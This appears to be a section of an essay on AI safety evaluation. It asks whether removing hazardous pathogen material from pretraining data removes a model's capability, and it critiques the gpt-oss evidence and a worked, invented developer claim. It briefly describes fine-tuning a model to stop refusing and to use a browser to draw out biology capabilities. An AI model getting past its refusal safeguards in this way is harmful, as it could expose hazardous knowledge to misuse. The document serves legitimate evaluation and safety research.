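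They compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose, and the best one got an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) But when they added this classifier as a second stage of the filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Judging a filter therefore requires retraining a model on the filtered data, even when the classifier scores well on test documents.

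### The report that filtering failed in gpt-oss

The most direct evidence from a much stronger model seems to point the other way. Casper and colleagues write that an implementation of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They cite *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports a narrower experiment than their description suggests.

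OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from gpt-oss's pretraining data, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To judge the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which had similar scores on general tests but whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models not to refuse questions and tested them on biology. The results for gpt-oss were in line with its general ability.

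OpenAI did not train a second gpt-oss on the full data, so this is not counterfactual retraining, and any other difference between the two models being compared could have hidden an effect of the halving. Halving is also a mild intervention. In the formula that Marosi and Antal tested on chess, keeping half of the training targets lowers the log odds by at most ln 2, or 0.69 logits, at each position, and the combined score moves by only about 0.4 to 0.5. A model that would have scored 60% would then drop to about 50%, or drop by less if the halved datasets held only part of the relevant text. A comparison between two different models could easily miss a drop of a few points.

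The comparison supports the claim that halving some biology datasets had no obvious effect on a capable model. It provides no evidence either way about the effects of removing biology completely or of the filters for hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues word their finding more carefully than the later citation does, writing that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They add that attackers may also gain little from a small amount of extra biology training.

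### What developers disclose

Almost nothing has been published about data removal at full scale. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what frontier developers had written about their own filtering. Several developers mentioned it, but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed, or how they judged its success. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that the documents published with models still often omit how much data the developer removed.

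The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes safety filtering for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and says filters for individual harms will be added later. It gives no amounts and no comparison with an unfiltered model.

A proper comparison at full scale would be expensive because it would require training a second frontier model. But developers could publish the share of tokens removed, the filter's catch rate on known examples and the results from smaller models at almost no cost. Without this information, an outsider can't tell a thorough removal from a superficial one.

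### An invented claim

Suppose a developer has removed text about handling a group of dangerous pathogens from the training data for its next frontier model. It has also run a removal experiment on models of three sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and tested them on 400 short-answer questions where guessing scores zero.

| Parameters | Trained on everything | Trained without the topic | Removal gap | Gap in log odds |
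|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 0.30 logits |
| 300 million | 11% | 6% | 5 points | 0.66 logits |
| 1 billion | 26% | 10% | 16 points | 1.15 logits |

The developer announces that filtering becomes more effective with scale and that its frontier model therefore lacks the capability. The first claim agrees with the figures and with the trend Rathi and Radford report for medical text, but the second does not follow from it.

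For the smallest models, the one-point gap is four questions out of 400, well within the noise, and a model that scores 4% on the full data has hardly any capability to lose. So only two sizes support the trend. A reviewer could ask how many seeds each arm had, and what happened when the developer removed the same amount of random text.

The reviewer should next ask what share of known examples the filter catches, where those examples came from, and whether they include forum posts and other languages. The same filter also misses more documents when there is more text. If the frontier model has two trillion parameters and trains on 42 trillion tokens of similar text, the filter will miss about 2,100 times as many documents as it did for the largest proxy.

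The word "capability" needs the same scrutiny, because short answers test only whether a model remembers facts, while someone handling a pathogen also needs to notice and correct problems. Even a perfect filter may not justify the developer in saying that the model lacks the capability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats this question formally. If no harmful document enters training, the finished parameters carry no information about those particular documents, but safe data can still support the harmful task.

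The most damaging figures are in the developer's own table, where the filtered models' accuracy rises from 3% to 10% as the models get larger. A straight line through the log odds reaches 89% at two trillion parameters, but this is too uncertain to be a forecast. The line rests on three points, one of them nearly uninformative, and the 95% range at that size runs from about 1% to more than 99.9%, even assuming the line stays straight. The experiment is therefore compatible with a frontier model knowing almost nothing or almost everything about these pathogens.

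### One run in between

The cheapest way to improve on this is to train a much larger proxy. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Training two such models, one with the topic in its data and one without, would use 0.24% of the compute of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about $1.2 million if the frontier run costs $500 million. This would cut the compute gap between the proxy and the frontier model from 4.2 million-fold to 850-fold.

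The developer should write down its prediction before the run. The straight line through the three small filtered models gives 55% at 70 billion parameters. Suppose the filtered model then scores 52%. Refitting the line to all four points predicts 87% for the frontier model, and the 95% range shrinks to between 79% and 92%. One run narrows the range this much because its model is so much larger than the other three, which leaves the slope of the line far less room to vary. If the filtered model had scored 15% instead, the straight line would be wrong, and the developer would have its first real evidence that the filtered model's progress levels off, though it would need a run at another size to find out where.

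One run at 70 billion parameters can't rule out an abrupt change over the last 850-fold increase in scale, but it can prevent an expensive mistake. Without such a run, as Casper and colleagues point out, developers may not discover that their filtering failed until the end of a long training run, when they would have to start again.

### Testing the finished model

Once the frontier model exists, the developer can measure its absolute level by giving it the 400 questions, which is more informative than extrapolating from any number of proxies.

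A model may score low because it refuses questions it could answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and to use a web browser, with rewards for good answers, it outscored human experts on the same questions. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Anyone testing a filtered model should train it in a similar way, with and without search, and should also train it on some of the removed text to see how quickly it gains the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attacks of this kind give only a lower bound on what a determined person could get out of a model, because someone else may find a better attack.

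The direct test can't measure the removal gap, so the proxies remain the only evidence of its size. Without a frontier model trained on all the data for comparison, the developer can't tell whether the filter caused a low score, or whether a high score would have been higher without it.

Each of the five kinds of claim therefore asks for something different from this developer.

| Claim about the frontier model | Evidence that would support it | Position after the three small sizes |
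|---|---|---|
| Rank: this topic matters more than others | Several removal sets of similar size, in the same order at every size up to 70 billion | Untested, as the developer removed only one topic |
| Sign: removal lowers the score | A gap well above seed noise and random removal, repeated at 70 billion | Likely, if the controls are sound |
| Size: removal lowers the score by a stated amount | A correct prediction of the gap at 70 billion, made beforehand | Unsupported |
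| Level: the score is below a stated threshold | A direct test of the finished model, with serious attempts to draw the knowledge out | Unsupported, and the trend points the other way |
| Document: these documents are the source | A new search at the larger size, and retraining without whatever it finds | Unsupported |

### Wording the result

Before the frontier run, and with only the three small sizes, the developer could fairly publish something like this:

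In models with 1 billion parameters, removing documents that a classifier rated as about these pathogens lowered accuracy on 400 short-answer questions from 26% to 10%. Removal will probably also lower the frontier model's score. But the filtered models' accuracy rose with size, so these experiments do not show that the frontier model will lack this knowledge.

A real statement would add the share of tokens removed, the number of seeds, the result of random removal and the filter's catch rate. It would also include the test's limits. For example, Glarou and Jaggi write that their medical results do not establish the same trends for genuinely hazardous capabilities or larger models.

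Once the frontier model is trained, the developer should rely first on a direct test of it. If the filtered model answers 84% of the questions, the developer must report that it has the knowledge, however wide the gap was in the proxies. If it answers 8%, the developer can report that it scored below the threshold set in advance when tested without search, after training to stop refusals and a stated amount of further training on the removed text. The developer can also say that the small-model results make filtering a likely cause. Saying that the model lacks the capability would go beyond these results, because that claim covers every other question, tool and later round of training.
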